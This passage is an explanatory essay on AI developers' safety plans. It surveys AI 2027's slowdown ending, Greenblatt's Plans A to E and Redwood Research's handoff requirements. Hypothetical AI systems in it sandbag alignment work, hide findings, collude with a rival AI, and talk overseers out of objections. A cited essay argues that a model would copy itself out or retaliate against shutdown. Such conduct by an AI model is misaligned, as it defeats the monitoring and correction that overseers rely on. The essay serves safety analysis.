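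These numbers are illustrations, and Dickens does not assign probabilities. Multiplying the numbers is correct only if the conditions are independent, and several are not. If AI improves gradually (condition 1), developers are more likely to have time for safeguards (condition 2). If alignment is fairly easy, a weaker AI can solve it (condition 8), and a weaker AI is less likely to be dangerous (condition 7). With eight conditions at 90% each, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 20%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together. The links between the conditions suggest that the chance is higher than the 43% that multiplication gives, but we can't tell from them how much higher.

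Fallbacks also change the result. Condition 5 already includes two, because it can be met in three ways. If each way had an independent 50% chance of working, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one worked. That figure is probably too high for DeepMind's plan, because Shah and colleagues say that bootstrapping needs an aligned model.

A fallback for the whole plan would help more. If the main plan has a 43% chance of success and a second plan would work in half the cases where the first fails, the total chance of success rises to about 71%. Dickens wants companies to publish plans with several routes that depend on different conditions. The ability to stop for a year or two could be one such fallback, because it would give developers time to replace a failed step, but they would have to notice the failure before it did irreversible harm.

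Some of the eight conditions are also less strict than the list suggests. For example, a company that cannot tell exactly which capabilities are dangerous can add safeguards early, though this has drawbacks. But condition 6 is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI did not give its superalignment team the computing power the team expected.

### Evidence from models below human level

Dickens drafted his criticism soon after DeepMind's plan came out, but by the time he published it in June 2026, he was no longer sure of the current state of the companies' plans. Shah and colleagues had called their approach exploratory and expected it to change. Anthropic returned to the subject in a 2026 essay on AI that builds its own successor. But the basic approach seems to have lasted, judging by Geoffrey Irving's June 2026 account of it.

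Irving, who worked on safety at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he co-founded Resolution, told Reed that the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are broadly similar. All three companies train their models to have a generally good character, use AI to help supervise AI, and monitor the results closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work, but he thinks nobody has a strong argument that it will, because the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects.

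Irving's doubts come partly from his work in about 2022 on Sparrow, a DeepMind model trained to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but would write racist poems. Irving recalls arguing about this in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who expected good behaviour to carry over from one kind of task to another as models grew. Sparrow is an old model, and Irving allows that newer ones may generalise better, but he does not think companies should count on it.

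Anthropic partly agrees with Irving, but hopes that automated researchers will find a better method in time. Irving objects that developers may not get a second chance. If an experiment to make a model more capable fails, they have a weak model and can try again, but a serious enough alignment failure could be irreversible.

Irving would therefore slow AI development now. Failing that, he would like governments to arrange a pause of at least a few months just before the most dangerous training runs, with staff and computing power moving from capabilities to safety. Developers could then use safer training methods that are two to ten times slower, which would be hard to do in a race. Irving thinks fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, could bring about a slowdown if they agreed. He says none of the company heads wants to hear this, because they will slow down only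 if the others do too.

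## The slowdown ending of the AI 2027 scenario

The companies' plans leave open what a developer would do, month by month, if it caught its best model scheming and decided to slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to imagine this in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, until they reached an ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing and misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. They then wrote a second ending that branches off in October 2027, in which OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control.

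### How OpenBrain comes to slow down

At first OpenBrain follows OpenAI's 2023 superalignment plan. In April 2027 it trains a new model, Agent-3, to follow a written set of principles, but its tests of whether the training worked are inconclusive. Agent-3 might have absorbed the principles, or it might be following them only until its circumstances change. Most of the people involved assume it has absorbed them, and the company uses Agent-3 to help align its successor.

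By August OpenBrain has a progress multiplier of 25, so its algorithms improve 25 times as fast as they would without AI. DeepCent, which stole one of OpenBrain's earlier models in February, has a multiplier of 10 and is two months behind.

Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, doing as much thinking as 15 million people. This raises the speedup in AI research to only about 50 times, because the copies share a limited supply of chips for their experiments.

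Agent-4 is scheming. Agent-3 discovers that adding random noise to Agent-4's network makes it better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been putting some of its ability into sabotaging them. Tools that examine its internal workings show it thinking about deception and takeover at odd moments, but these tools often raise false alarms. The safety team asks to suspend Agent-4. The company's leaders hesitate, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind.

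Then someone leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down and reassess.

### From Agent-4 to Safer-4

OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but cuts off the shared memory through which its copies communicate, so they have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can monitor. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. Only about ten experienced people with access to Agent-4 had been working on how to align superhuman AI, so the newcomers increase the available expertise fivefold.

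The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask them the same questions about their earlier work. The versions can't coordinate their answers, and they contradict one another. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to interpret a neural network's internals, and had hidden this so that it could align the next model to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to Agent-3 and other older models.

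Agent-4 reasoned in long strings of numbers that people could not read. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English, and OpenBrain avoids training it to make its reasoning look good. Safer-1 multiplies the pace of AI research by 20, down from 70 with Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can follow its thinking well enough to notice any serious plot. According to a footnote, OpenBrain used the misaligned Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because people could no longer keep up with AI research.

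By November OpenBrain is losing its lead. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to shut down the most advanced AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%.

DeepCent nevertheless catches up in December. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspection agency, but do not reach an agreement.

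Meanwhile, hundreds of alignment researchers join OpenBrain and use Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which is ready by January 2028. Safer-2 is aligned, its reasoning is readable, and it is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. In February, Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model. Safer-4 follows in April and is superintelligent.

| Date | OpenBrain's main model | Progress multiplier |
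|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |
| October 2027, before the shutdown | Agent-4 | 70 |
| October 2027, after the shutdown | Safer-1 | 20 |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | about 70, if it matches October's Agent-4 |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200 |
| April 2028 | Safer-4 | not given |

OpenBrain gives up some capability in October, recovers it by January and then progresses faster than before. It reaches superintelligence about four months later than in the racing ending, where it does so in December 2027. Even at its slowest, it has a multiplier of 20, higher than at any time before the summer of 2027.

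When Safer-4 arrives, OpenBrain's researchers disagree about whether it is aligned. The evidence looks good, but AI systems produced most of it. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is so close.

In July 2028 Safer-4 makes a deal with DeepCent's newest model, which is misaligned and betrays China in return for a share of the resources in space. The two systems design a joint successor to enforce the deal, and chips that can run only that successor. By then, according to *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Safer-4 is in practice making nearly all the most important decisions. The committee could still object, but Safer-4 has talked it out of every previous objection. The story ends in 2030 with a bloodless, AI-assisted coup in China and a world government under American control.

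### Five years of research in three months

Suppose Safer-1 speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up progress in algorithms. About three months pass between the vote and the arrival of Safer-2, so the slowdown provides

0.25 years × 20 = 5 years of research.

This is probably too generous, because OpenBrain spends October building Safer-1, which leaves about two months to use it, equivalent to about 40 months of research. The hundreds of extra researchers arrive only in the last month, which accounts for 20 of those 40 months.

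AI 2027 gives multipliers for AI research in general but none for alignment research, which probably speeds up less. It describes Agent-3 as worse at alignment research than at capabilities research, partly because its training included very little alignment work and partly because alignment research is inherently harder to train for. OpenBrain also does not fully trust its models, so people have to read reports on the experiments and argue about what the results mean. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed and Safer-1 does the rest 20 times faster, the overall speedup is about 6.9 times, and three months produce about 1.7 years' worth of research.

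The value of a year of research also depends on how many people would have been doing it. Five years of work by OpenBrain's original ten specialists is 50 person-years, while five years of work by 300 people is 1,500. AI 2027 estimates that the alignment work in this ending would take hundreds of top researchers many years without AI. Even the larger total is enough only if "many years" means about five.

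AI 2027 suggests that speed is not the main problem. Between June and August 2027, OpenBrain's research multiplier rises from 10 to 25. If that multiplier applied to alignment research, those three months would provide between two and a half and six years of it, yet OpenBrain still produces Agent-4, which is misaligned. According to a footnote, the company has plenty of AI labour but too little human judgement, because it can't trust Agent-3 to tell good solutions from ones that only look good. After the vote to slow down, Safer-1 is no faster than Agent-3 was in August, but OpenBrain has far more experts, and they can read what the model is thinking.

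This makes quick experiments possible. OpenBrain trains many versions of the model in different ways, then reads their reasoning to see which intended principles each has absorbed. Most versions turn out misaligned, but the researchers can see how each attempt went wrong and change the training, and these trials lead to Safer-2. AI 2027 also suggests spending perhaps 40% of the computing power for training on alignment, instead of 1%.

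Safer-3 uses a more advanced design, closer to Agent-4's, and people can no longer read its reasoning. Safer-2 has to oversee it, as Safer-3 later oversees Safer-4. The authors think a multiplier above about 25 requires AI that chooses experiments better than the best human researchers do. Safer-1 is just below that level and Safer-3 is far above it. One month at a multiplier of 70 and two at 200 would nominally add 39 years of research before Safer-4. But people can check very little of this work, and capabilities research continues at the same time.

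AI 2027 never had a quantitative forecast for alignment like the one it had for capabilities. Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast, that the team worked out at a whiteboard what each AI model would want and why, mostly following its own intuitions. Lifland has since tried a simple model in which the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment and how good its leaders' decisions are. This model leaves out what Lifland considers the difficult part, which is working out how training shapes an AI system's goals.

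### What has to go right

The slowdown depends first on OpenBrain catching Agent-4's scheme. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a real company would miss it, since Agent-4 is already better than people at AI research. If nobody notices, there is no memo to leak, and Agent-4 goes on to design its successor.

Catching Agent-4 is not enough either. Before the leak, OpenBrain's leaders had the evidence and kept using Agent-4. Without public pressure, they would probably have settled for the extra training and better monitoring that the chief executive proposes, which fail in the racing ending. The leak is not enough on its own, because it happens in both endings. In the racing ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, so humanity's survival depends on two members' votes.

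Agent-4 then has to let OpenBrain shut it down. *Thoughts on AI 2027* considers this unlikely. The essay gives only its author's views, but it appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. It treats the racing ending as the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". It argues that a real Agent-4 would have read the scenario and known that a committee might shut it down, so it would have copied itself out of the company's data centres in advance or arranged for something bad to happen if anyone turned it off.

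Lifland told AXRP that a misaligned model might prefer to stay inside its company. The leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped model would struggle to keep up with the models still inside, and it might get caught. If it stays and behaves well, the company will let it make more and more decisions, and the government may too. But Lifland accepted that a model might escape if it had little to lose, for example because it could not align its successor to itself. Agent-4 is in much the same position after the vote, so Lifland's argument explains why it stays in September better than why it is still there in late October.

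OpenBrain also needs an older model to fall back on. AI 2027 describes Agent-3 as misaligned but not actively working against the company. If Agent-3 were scheming too, OpenBrain would have to go back to an even weaker model, or to people working without AI, who would make only three months of progress in three months. Agent-4's part in training Safer-1 makes this condition harder to meet, because a scheming model that helps build its replacement could tamper with it.

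The plan also works only if requiring readable reasoning doesn't slow research too much. The requirement cuts the multiplier from 70 to 20, but Safer-2 makes up the difference within about two months. If the requirement had cut the multiplier to 5, three months would have provided 15 months of research instead of five years, and DeepCent would have moved ahead.

Models that reason in English may never speed up research by a factor of 20. OpenBrain would then need another design that was both powerful and readable, and nobody knows what that would be. AI 2027 predicted that companies would adopt unreadable reasoning by April 2027 because it can pass more than 1,000 times as much information from one step to the next. But it also said that the first models to automate AI research might still reason mostly in English, which would make misalignment much easier to detect. Slower AI progress would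 have strengthened the case against readable models. The authors' 2026 estimates, discussed below, put progress only a little behind the scenario's schedule, though current speedups are still far below 20.

Readable reasoning is also useful only if it remains honest. The MIRI essay argues that once developers select strongly for models that seem safe, they are training models to pass their own test. As with Anthropic's bumpers, the version that passes may only be the one that hides its aims best. OpenBrain's safeguards make hiding harder. Other software rewords Safer-1's reasoning so that it can't pass on coded messages, and on large tasks separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out. These measures would stop some kinds of deception, but repeated selection would still favor models that hide their aims.

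The seizure of computing power gives OpenBrain five times as much as its foreign rival DeepCent, instead of twice as much, and keeps other American companies from overtaking it during the slowdown. The seizure works because the other companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, in return for a place in the merged project. A legal fight lasting a few months would have taken up the whole slowdown.

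Finally, DeepCent has to be unable to pull ahead. A rival two months behind OpenBrain's pace in the racing ending would have superintelligence by February 2028, two months before Safer-4. DeepCent doesn't manage this, partly because it has few chips and partly because American cyberattacks slow it by about 25% in December and 40% in February. With as many chips as OpenBrain and no sabotage, DeepCent would probably have won the race with a misaligned model.

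The MIRI essay doubts that either country could realistically stop. If one side went back to a weaker model, the other would overtake it. If both paused, opponents of the pause would take the models elsewhere and start again. According to the essay, only a global moratorium could work, and it would be extremely hard to achieve. The essay still supports slowing AI down, but argues that the scenario makes this look too easy.

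### Why the ending is not a plan

Kokotajlo and colleagues agree with some of this criticism. They write that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation and that it makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions". They endorse the decision to slow down, but they don't endorse many of the decisions that follow. The ending is their best guess at how people might muddle through from the same bad position in October 2027. Their later AI 2040 scenario sets out what they would recommend instead.

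Lifland said on AXRP that the team had wanted a safer ending and spent some time trying to write one that would end well even if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They gave up because they could not find a believable way for governments to allow a longer slowdown. In the published ending, OpenBrain has too little time to be confident that its methods work, but they do. Lifland agreed with Filan that humanity gets luckier than it should at several points.

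The authors published the ending partly because they thought OpenAI and Anthropic were aiming for something like it. They wanted the companies to write down in similar detail what success would look like. From conversations with people at the leading companies, they had the impression that most did not expect to need a slowdown.

### How the authors' forecasts have changed

The AI Futures Project first revised its forecasts towards slower progress. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models did. One main reason was that it assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

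AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then shifted the forecasts back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has advanced at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, compared with March 2027 for a similar milestone in the scenario.

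Kokotajlo also made a simpler estimate, which assumes that AI currently doubles the speed of coding, a gain of 1 over working without it. If an automated coder means a 20-fold speedup, this gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Kokotajlo expects each doubling to take five months, so the process would take about 21 months and end in the spring of 2028. These figures cover only coding, so the speedup for research as a whole would be smaller.

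The speed of AI progress after that matters more for the slowdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated about a year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. Lifland's median for a similar interval is now two years, with about a one in five chance that it takes ten years or more. The group's latest model also includes the time needed to retrain a system after researchers find a better algorithm, which makes very fast progress less likely. The slowdown ending leaves little room for such delays, since OpenBrain trains four new generations of models in about six months.

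The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds no sign that China has merged its AI projects as it does in the scenario, and estimates that China is about six months behind. In the scenario, DeepCent is only two months behind by the time of the vote, so a real American developer might have more time before a Chinese company overtook it. But Lifland told AXRP that the team now expects the leading American companies to be closer together than in the scenario. A company that slowed down alone could then lose its lead to an American rival within weeks, so it would need an agreement with other American companies before it needed one with China.

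## Greenblatt's plans and the company that spends its lead on safety

A slowdown lasts only as long as the people who control AI development allow it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted strategies by how much political will exists for a slowdown, and so by how much time developers get for safety work.

Plan A needs strong international cooperation. It gains about ten years, during which AI capabilities grow slowly while governments and companies invest heavily in safety. In Plan B the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C the leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months and uses it to reduce the risk of misalignment before a quick and probably rough handoff. Plan D is for a company whose leaders mostly won't cooperate. A small team there gets some computing power, tries to extract useful safety research from the company's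 models, and prepares a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E almost nobody is trying, and the most useful thing to do is build political will.

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He nevertheless concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

The basic inequality, T × s ≥ W, shows how much the plans differ in the research they could pay for:

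| Plan | Who has to cooperate | Time gained | Research at a safety speedup of 3 | At a speedup of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, including rivals | About 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 9 years | 10 to 30 years |
| C | The leading company's management | 2 to 9 months | 6 to 27 months | 1.7 to 7.5 years |
| D | A small team | No slowdown | – | – |
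| E | Nobody | No slowdown | – | – |

The table overstates how much research Plan A would provide, because for much of a ten-year slowdown AI wouldn't be able to speed up research tenfold. But ten years of human research without any help from AI is more than Plan C provides in its best case in the table.

### Plan C in four phases

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project worked out Plan C in a 2026 alignment roadmap, a supplement to the Project's *AI 2040*. They call the roadmap a very rough draft. They assume a company that would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of takeover, but whose leaders still lean towards pressing on and would accept a lot of risk to stay ahead.

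The preparation phase has already begun. AI systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly and don't yet transform safety research. This phase ends when AI accelerates labour in AI research threefold, or when it can do virtually all of a fairly senior research engineer's job as it was in early 2025.

In the next phase, scheming models could cause serious problems, but models are very useful for research. The company keeps building stronger models while trying to limit the danger and get good safety work out of the ones it has. Greenblatt's plans rely on AI control until the handoff.

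The pause starts when models reach a level that Greenblatt and Larsen call Min-H, for "minimum handoff". This is the lowest level of general ability at which a model could take over AI research and technical safety work, provided that developers also aligned it and improved a few narrow skills. The model may well be misaligned at first, so the company stops increasing general capabilities and spends most of its remaining lead on making it trustworthy.

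After the handoff, AI systems run the project, and the people in the company no longer need an overall strategy.

The company would pause at Min-H because weaker models would do too little research in a lead of a few months, and stronger ones would be more dangerous without necessarily producing more research that people can use. This argument assumes that the risk of reaching Min-H is fairly low compared with the risk of going beyond it.

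It also assumes that Min-H is a modest level of ability, but Redwood Research points out that it might not be. Safety strategy offers few examples to learn from, so a handoff may require models that learn from limited experience as efficiently as top human experts. Such a model could also train on far more experience than any person gets in a lifetime, and could quickly become superhuman at most things. Redwood guesses that a handoff doesn't need this kind of learning, but it isn't confident. If a handoff does need it, the plan's stopping point is already very dangerous.

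### When to stop earlier or later

The company should pause before Min-H if it can't keep models under control up to that point, although Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some risk of losing control in exchange for more time at Min-H. With an unusually large lead, the company could also pause earlier and still have time for another pause later.

When security is poor, a company can slow down early and lose almost none of its lead. If Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing American models and algorithms, an American company that slows down also slows them, and it could match the pace that China would manage on its own. There might then never be a clear pause, just a long period of slower progress.

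Going past Min-H without a handoff makes sense if the models' ability, rather than people's ability to follow the research, limits progress, or if developers have a method they are confident will prevent scheming at higher capability levels. A safety team under Plan D may have no choice, since it can't stop its company from training stronger models and may need those models' help to finish even basic preparations.

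Greenblatt and Larsen think companies will tend to raise capabilities too fast and, because they want to keep people involved, hand off too late. People would then gradually lose track of what the systems were doing, and the handoff would happen without anyone deciding on it. They think it would be safer to measure the thresholds and hand off deliberately.

### Why some of the lead must remain

A company that used up its whole lead on the pause would leave its AI systems no time to do their job. Those systems have to align each new generation while less careful rivals catch up, or find some way to slow the rivals down. If their alignment method needed few resources, they could give it away and competitors would probably use it. If it still needed a lot, they would have to stay ahead of the competitors, get governments to regulate them, or sabotage them.

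Redwood Research guesses that AI systems that start out well enough aligned would have a better than 90% chance of managing these risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. This guess excludes the chance that the handoff itself is bad.

How much lead is enough depends on how much extra work alignment needs. Let R be the time a reckless rival would need to get from Min-H to systems powerful enough to end the danger from competitors. Suppose that for every hour of capabilities work, the careful project must do x hours of work to keep its successors aligned and competent. With the same resources, it takes (1 + x) × R, so it needs a lead of

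x × R.

If R is two months and x is 0.5, a one-month lead is just enough. If x is 1, the project needs two months, and if x is 10, it needs twenty. Redwood thinks the true burden could be anywhere from negligible to about ten times the capabilities work. The AI systems may be able to reduce the lead they need by gaining time, for example by negotiating with rivals, but at the upper end of that range they would have to gain a lot of it.

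Greenblatt and Larsen write that misaligned AI takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C, and they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable. They defend the plan by arguing that the alternatives open to such a company may be worse.

One alternative is for the company to stop improving capabilities, let rivals overtake it, and put everything into safety research that the new leader might use. This would be a believable signal of concern because the company would be giving up so much. Greenblatt and Larsen suspect that this may, in hindsight, turn out to have been the morally right choice, but they doubt that chief executives would allow it. Another alternative is to make digital copies of human brains, which could do the research at AI speed without anyone having to trust an AI's judgement. This might take three to five years even with powerful AI and a massive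 effort, and Plan C provides only months.

### How much faster would safety research go?

Greenblatt estimates that safety research would speed up by about 3 times on average while AI's labour acceleration in AI research rises from 3 to 15. The upper figure corresponds to a superhuman coder. One version of the estimate uses the rule

safety speedup = (labour acceleration in AI research)^0.6.

This gives 1.9 at the beginning of the period and 5.1 at the end. The logarithmic midpoint of 3 and 15 is 6.7, which gives 3.1, so the rule is consistent with the average of 3. To make safety research ten times faster, AI would have to accelerate labour by a factor of about 46.

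It is tempting to compare 5.1 with 15 and conclude that safety falls behind by a factor of three. But 15 measures only labour. Under the rough formula in the first section, algorithmic progress rises as labour^0.55:

| Labour acceleration in AI research | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Safety speedup by the 0.6 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 13 | 16 |

If the 0.6 rule describes the overall speed of safety research, safety roughly keeps up with capabilities. If it describes only safety labour, the result depends on how much safety research needs computing power. Safety progress can be modelled as safety labour to the power a. At a labour acceleration of 15, safety labour speeds up by a factor of 15^0.6, or about 5.1, under the rule. If a is 0.75, safety progress speeds up by 5.1^0.75, or about 3.4, which is less than the 4.4 for algorithms. For safety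 to keep up, a would have to be 0.55/0.6, or about 0.92, which would mean that computing power hardly matters to safety research.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect labour to matter more, relative to chips, in safety research than in capabilities research. Working out an argument or studying a model's behaviour often takes fewer chips than testing a new way to train large models. Redwood expects this advantage to grow as AI makes intellectual work plentiful while chips stay scarce. That helps, but an exponent of 0.92 is still high for a field that also has to train and test models.

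None of these figures covers the pause itself, when the models would be better. Larsen's 80% interval for the speedup of AI research at Min-H is 5 to 100 times, which under the 0.6 rule means a speedup of safety research of 2.6 to 16 times. If the company's lead is two to nine months and it saves one month for after the handoff, the pause lasts one to eight months. It could therefore provide from under three months to more than ten years of safety research. The upper figure is probably too high, since Greenblatt expects safety to fall slightly further behind once AI passes the level of a superhuman coder.

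### Why safety research lags

The main reason is that much safety research is hard to check. Companies can train a model to write faster code by timing the code, but they have no such score for an argument about how a future system's goals might change. Models trained on human approval may learn to produce arguments that sound good, whether or not they are valid, and Greenblatt and Larsen think current models are quite good at imitating valid philosophy. Safety research is also a small and new field, so skills that models learn elsewhere may transfer poorly.

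Commercial pressure adds to this. A company that trains its models to do AI research gets better models and more revenue, and it notices quickly if the training fails. It gets no such feedback on whether its models have good judgement about questions that nobody can settle for years. Redwood Research thinks ordinary commercial work will solve a reasonable part of the problem, but not enough of it. It expects some progress because customers also want help with tasks that are hard to check.

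Waiting for people to understand the results also slows safety research more than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can often adopt a training method because it works, even if they don't know why. Safety researchers need to know whether a method will still work on systems they haven't built. A scheming model that did poor work on purpose could also look just like a model that isn't very good at safety research.

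Developers could try to close the gap by training models in conceptual reasoning. One suggestion is to give a model only what people knew in 2005 and see whether it can work out ideas about AI strategy that look sensible today. Another is to ask it to reproduce unpublished research. If this training worked, models would reach Min-H at a lower level of general ability, when they are less likely to scheme. But the training would also make them better at reasoning about their own goals and at plotting, and would probably speed up capabilities research. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much of the improvement is limited to the skills needed for safety work.

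### The case for an early handoff

If the pace of human understanding limits safety research, the obvious way to speed up the research is to continue without waiting for people to understand it. A September 2026 reconstruction of Greenblatt's reasoning quantifies this argument.

A responsible company has a rival about three months away from runaway self-improvement. To deal with that safely, the company needs advances in machine learning, philosophy and the theory of agents that would take people 25 to 125 years. Three months is a quarter of a year, so the work exceeds the available time by a factor of

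25 / 0.25 = 100 to 125 / 0.25 = 500.

If people insist on understanding the work well enough that a scheming system would have only a 5% chance of deceiving them, checking the research is roughly as hard as doing it. With AI help in checking, they might work 10 times faster and do two and a half years of research in three months. The company needs 10 to 50 times that much.

AI systems that don't have to wait for people could supposedly work up to 500 times faster, so the company should hand alignment research off to them early. It should use the weakest models that are good enough, because it has no protection if they turn out to be scheming. It should also not spend too long evaluating them, because they need the remaining time for the research. If the company delays, its models may no longer be able to finish before the deadline. It would then have to train stronger ones, which would use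 up more of the lead and so make even stronger models necessary.

### Where the 500 comes from

The argument builds its speedup from separate gains:

- AI systems think about 50 times faster than people.
- Going from 1,000 human researchers to 100,000 AI systems adds a factor of 10 to 20.
- Working around the clock adds a factor of 3.
- Better coordination, and better records of which ways of thinking lead to good results, add something more.

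Multiplying the first three gives

50 × 10 × 3 = 1,500 to 50 × 20 × 3 = 3,000.

This is three to six times the 500 that the argument requires, even before counting better coordination, so 500 is rounded down and leaves some room for error. But if the 50 already reflects how much a system gets done in a calendar day, including a separate factor for working around the clock counts the same gain twice. Without that factor, the product falls to between 500 and 1,000.

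The second factor is more cautious than it looks, because a hundred times as many researchers produce only 10 to 20 times as much. Output therefore grows as the number of researchers to the power of 0.5 to 0.65. Conceptual work may be harder to divide among researchers than this implies. If the exponent were 0.3, a hundredfold increase in researchers would multiply output by only 4, and the product of the factors would be 600, or 200 without the factor for working hours.

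These are all gains in labour, and experiments still take time. By Amdahl's law, if AI does most of the work 1,500 times faster, the overall speedup reaches 500 only if no more than about 0.13% of the work stays at its old speed. With 1% at the old speed, the overall speedup is 94. With 10%, it is just under 10, no more than the speedup expected with careful human checking. A handoff removes only the delay from human involvement, so the argument works only if nearly all the remaining work is thinking, or if AI systems can avoid most of the slow experiments.

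The argument also calculates the required speedup by dividing the work by the full three months, but the systems may have less time. If the company spends two months preparing the handoff, the systems have one month left and need a speedup of 300 to 1,500 times. At 500 times, they would complete about 42 years' worth of research, which is enough for only the easier half of the range.

The workload may be the least certain estimate, since nobody knows whether 25 years is too high or 125 too low, and the advice depends on it. Redwood Research argues that it matters little whether the first systems to take over are 20 or 500 times faster than people, because people will need at least a few months to make the handoff safe, which will take longer than the systems' own research. That is right if the systems then need two years' worth of research, which takes them about five weeks at a speedup of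 20 and a day and a half at 500. But if they need 25 years' worth, a speedup of 20 takes fifteen months. Redwood would answer that the first systems can negotiate for more time or decide to hand over to faster ones, but handing over to faster ones brings back the dangers that an early handoff is supposed to avoid.

A handoff speeds up research, but it also makes scheming systems more likely to succeed. They succeed 5% of the time under careful checking and nearly always after a handoff. If p is the chance that the systems are scheming, the handoff adds about 0.95 × p to the risk. When p is 20%, the handoff is worth doing only if the extra research reduces the danger from rivals and other outside threats by more than 19 percentage points.

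That comparison still leaves out when a disaster would happen. During six months of delay, the rival might suffer a setback or governments might intervene. A handoff to scheming systems in the first month would eliminate those chances. The argument also assumes that larger models are more likely to scheme, which may be false. If larger models learn from fewer examples, developers could train them on a small set of carefully graded tasks, with fewer of the grading errors that teach models to cheat.

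### What a handoff requires

Redwood divides the requirements for the AI systems into three. They must not be scheming. They must try to do what people want, even on huge, open-ended tasks that nobody can check. And they must have the skills the job requires, including conceptual research, strategy and judging uncertain evidence.

The first AI systems don't need to be perfect. Redwood hopes for what it calls a "Basin of Good Deference". If the first systems are aligned and wise enough, they will make their successors more so, and small faults will shrink with each generation, like a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. Otherwise, the faults may grow. Redwood is fairly confident that such a basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach.

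The suggested target is AI with the judgement of top human experts in safety research. Those experts disagree about a great deal, but Redwood thinks their level of judgement would be good enough, because AI systems could pursue several approaches at once and settle many disagreements by experiment. Judgement that is poor but still within the range of sensible experts might make the work five times slower. That could cause a project with a month of lead to fail, even if no single mistake is a catastrophe.

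The systems must also stay aligned over a long period of subjective time. Redwood describes thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working for months at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that speed, each copy does more than twelve years of thinking in three months, and the copies mostly talk to one another. These conversations could lead them to strange beliefs even if none of them was scheming at the start.

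Developers can test for some of this. If the systems will have five months after the handoff, a one-month trial would cover a fifth of that time, or about four years of work at 50 times human speed. Redwood thinks judging the results is a bigger difficulty than the length of the trial, because in fields where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, people would need years to decide whether the systems had done well. Developers can instead test the systems on subjects that people understand better, such as areas of physics with the later discoveries removed from the training data, and hope the results carry over to alignment. Redwood expects this to be messy if developers have only a few months, and much easier if they have a few years.

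Developers can set a less demanding standard by asking whether the AI systems are safer than the people they would replace, rather than whether they are safe. Human overseers make mistakes, leak secrets and get tired of alarms. They can also lose real influence while still formally approving everything. Suppose AI systems complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. That is about twenty working years of research every day. Reviewing each task for five minutes would keep more than a hundred people busy full time, and five minutes is not enough to judge half a day's research.

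On this view, developers should hand off when the AI systems are at least as capable as their overseers and at least as likely to keep behaving well once in charge. Developers can test capability much as they assess job candidates. Trustworthiness is harder to test, because a scheming system would also perform well. This standard is also low when human oversight has already become a formality, because replacing the overseers may then add no risk without making the situation safe.

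More fundamentally, sceptics doubt that people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI that can. If a foundation were wrong about when powerful AI will arrive, and always gave its essay prizes to entries that reassured it, an AI trained on its verdicts would learn to be reassuring. With more time to think, the AI would produce longer and more convincing reassurance.

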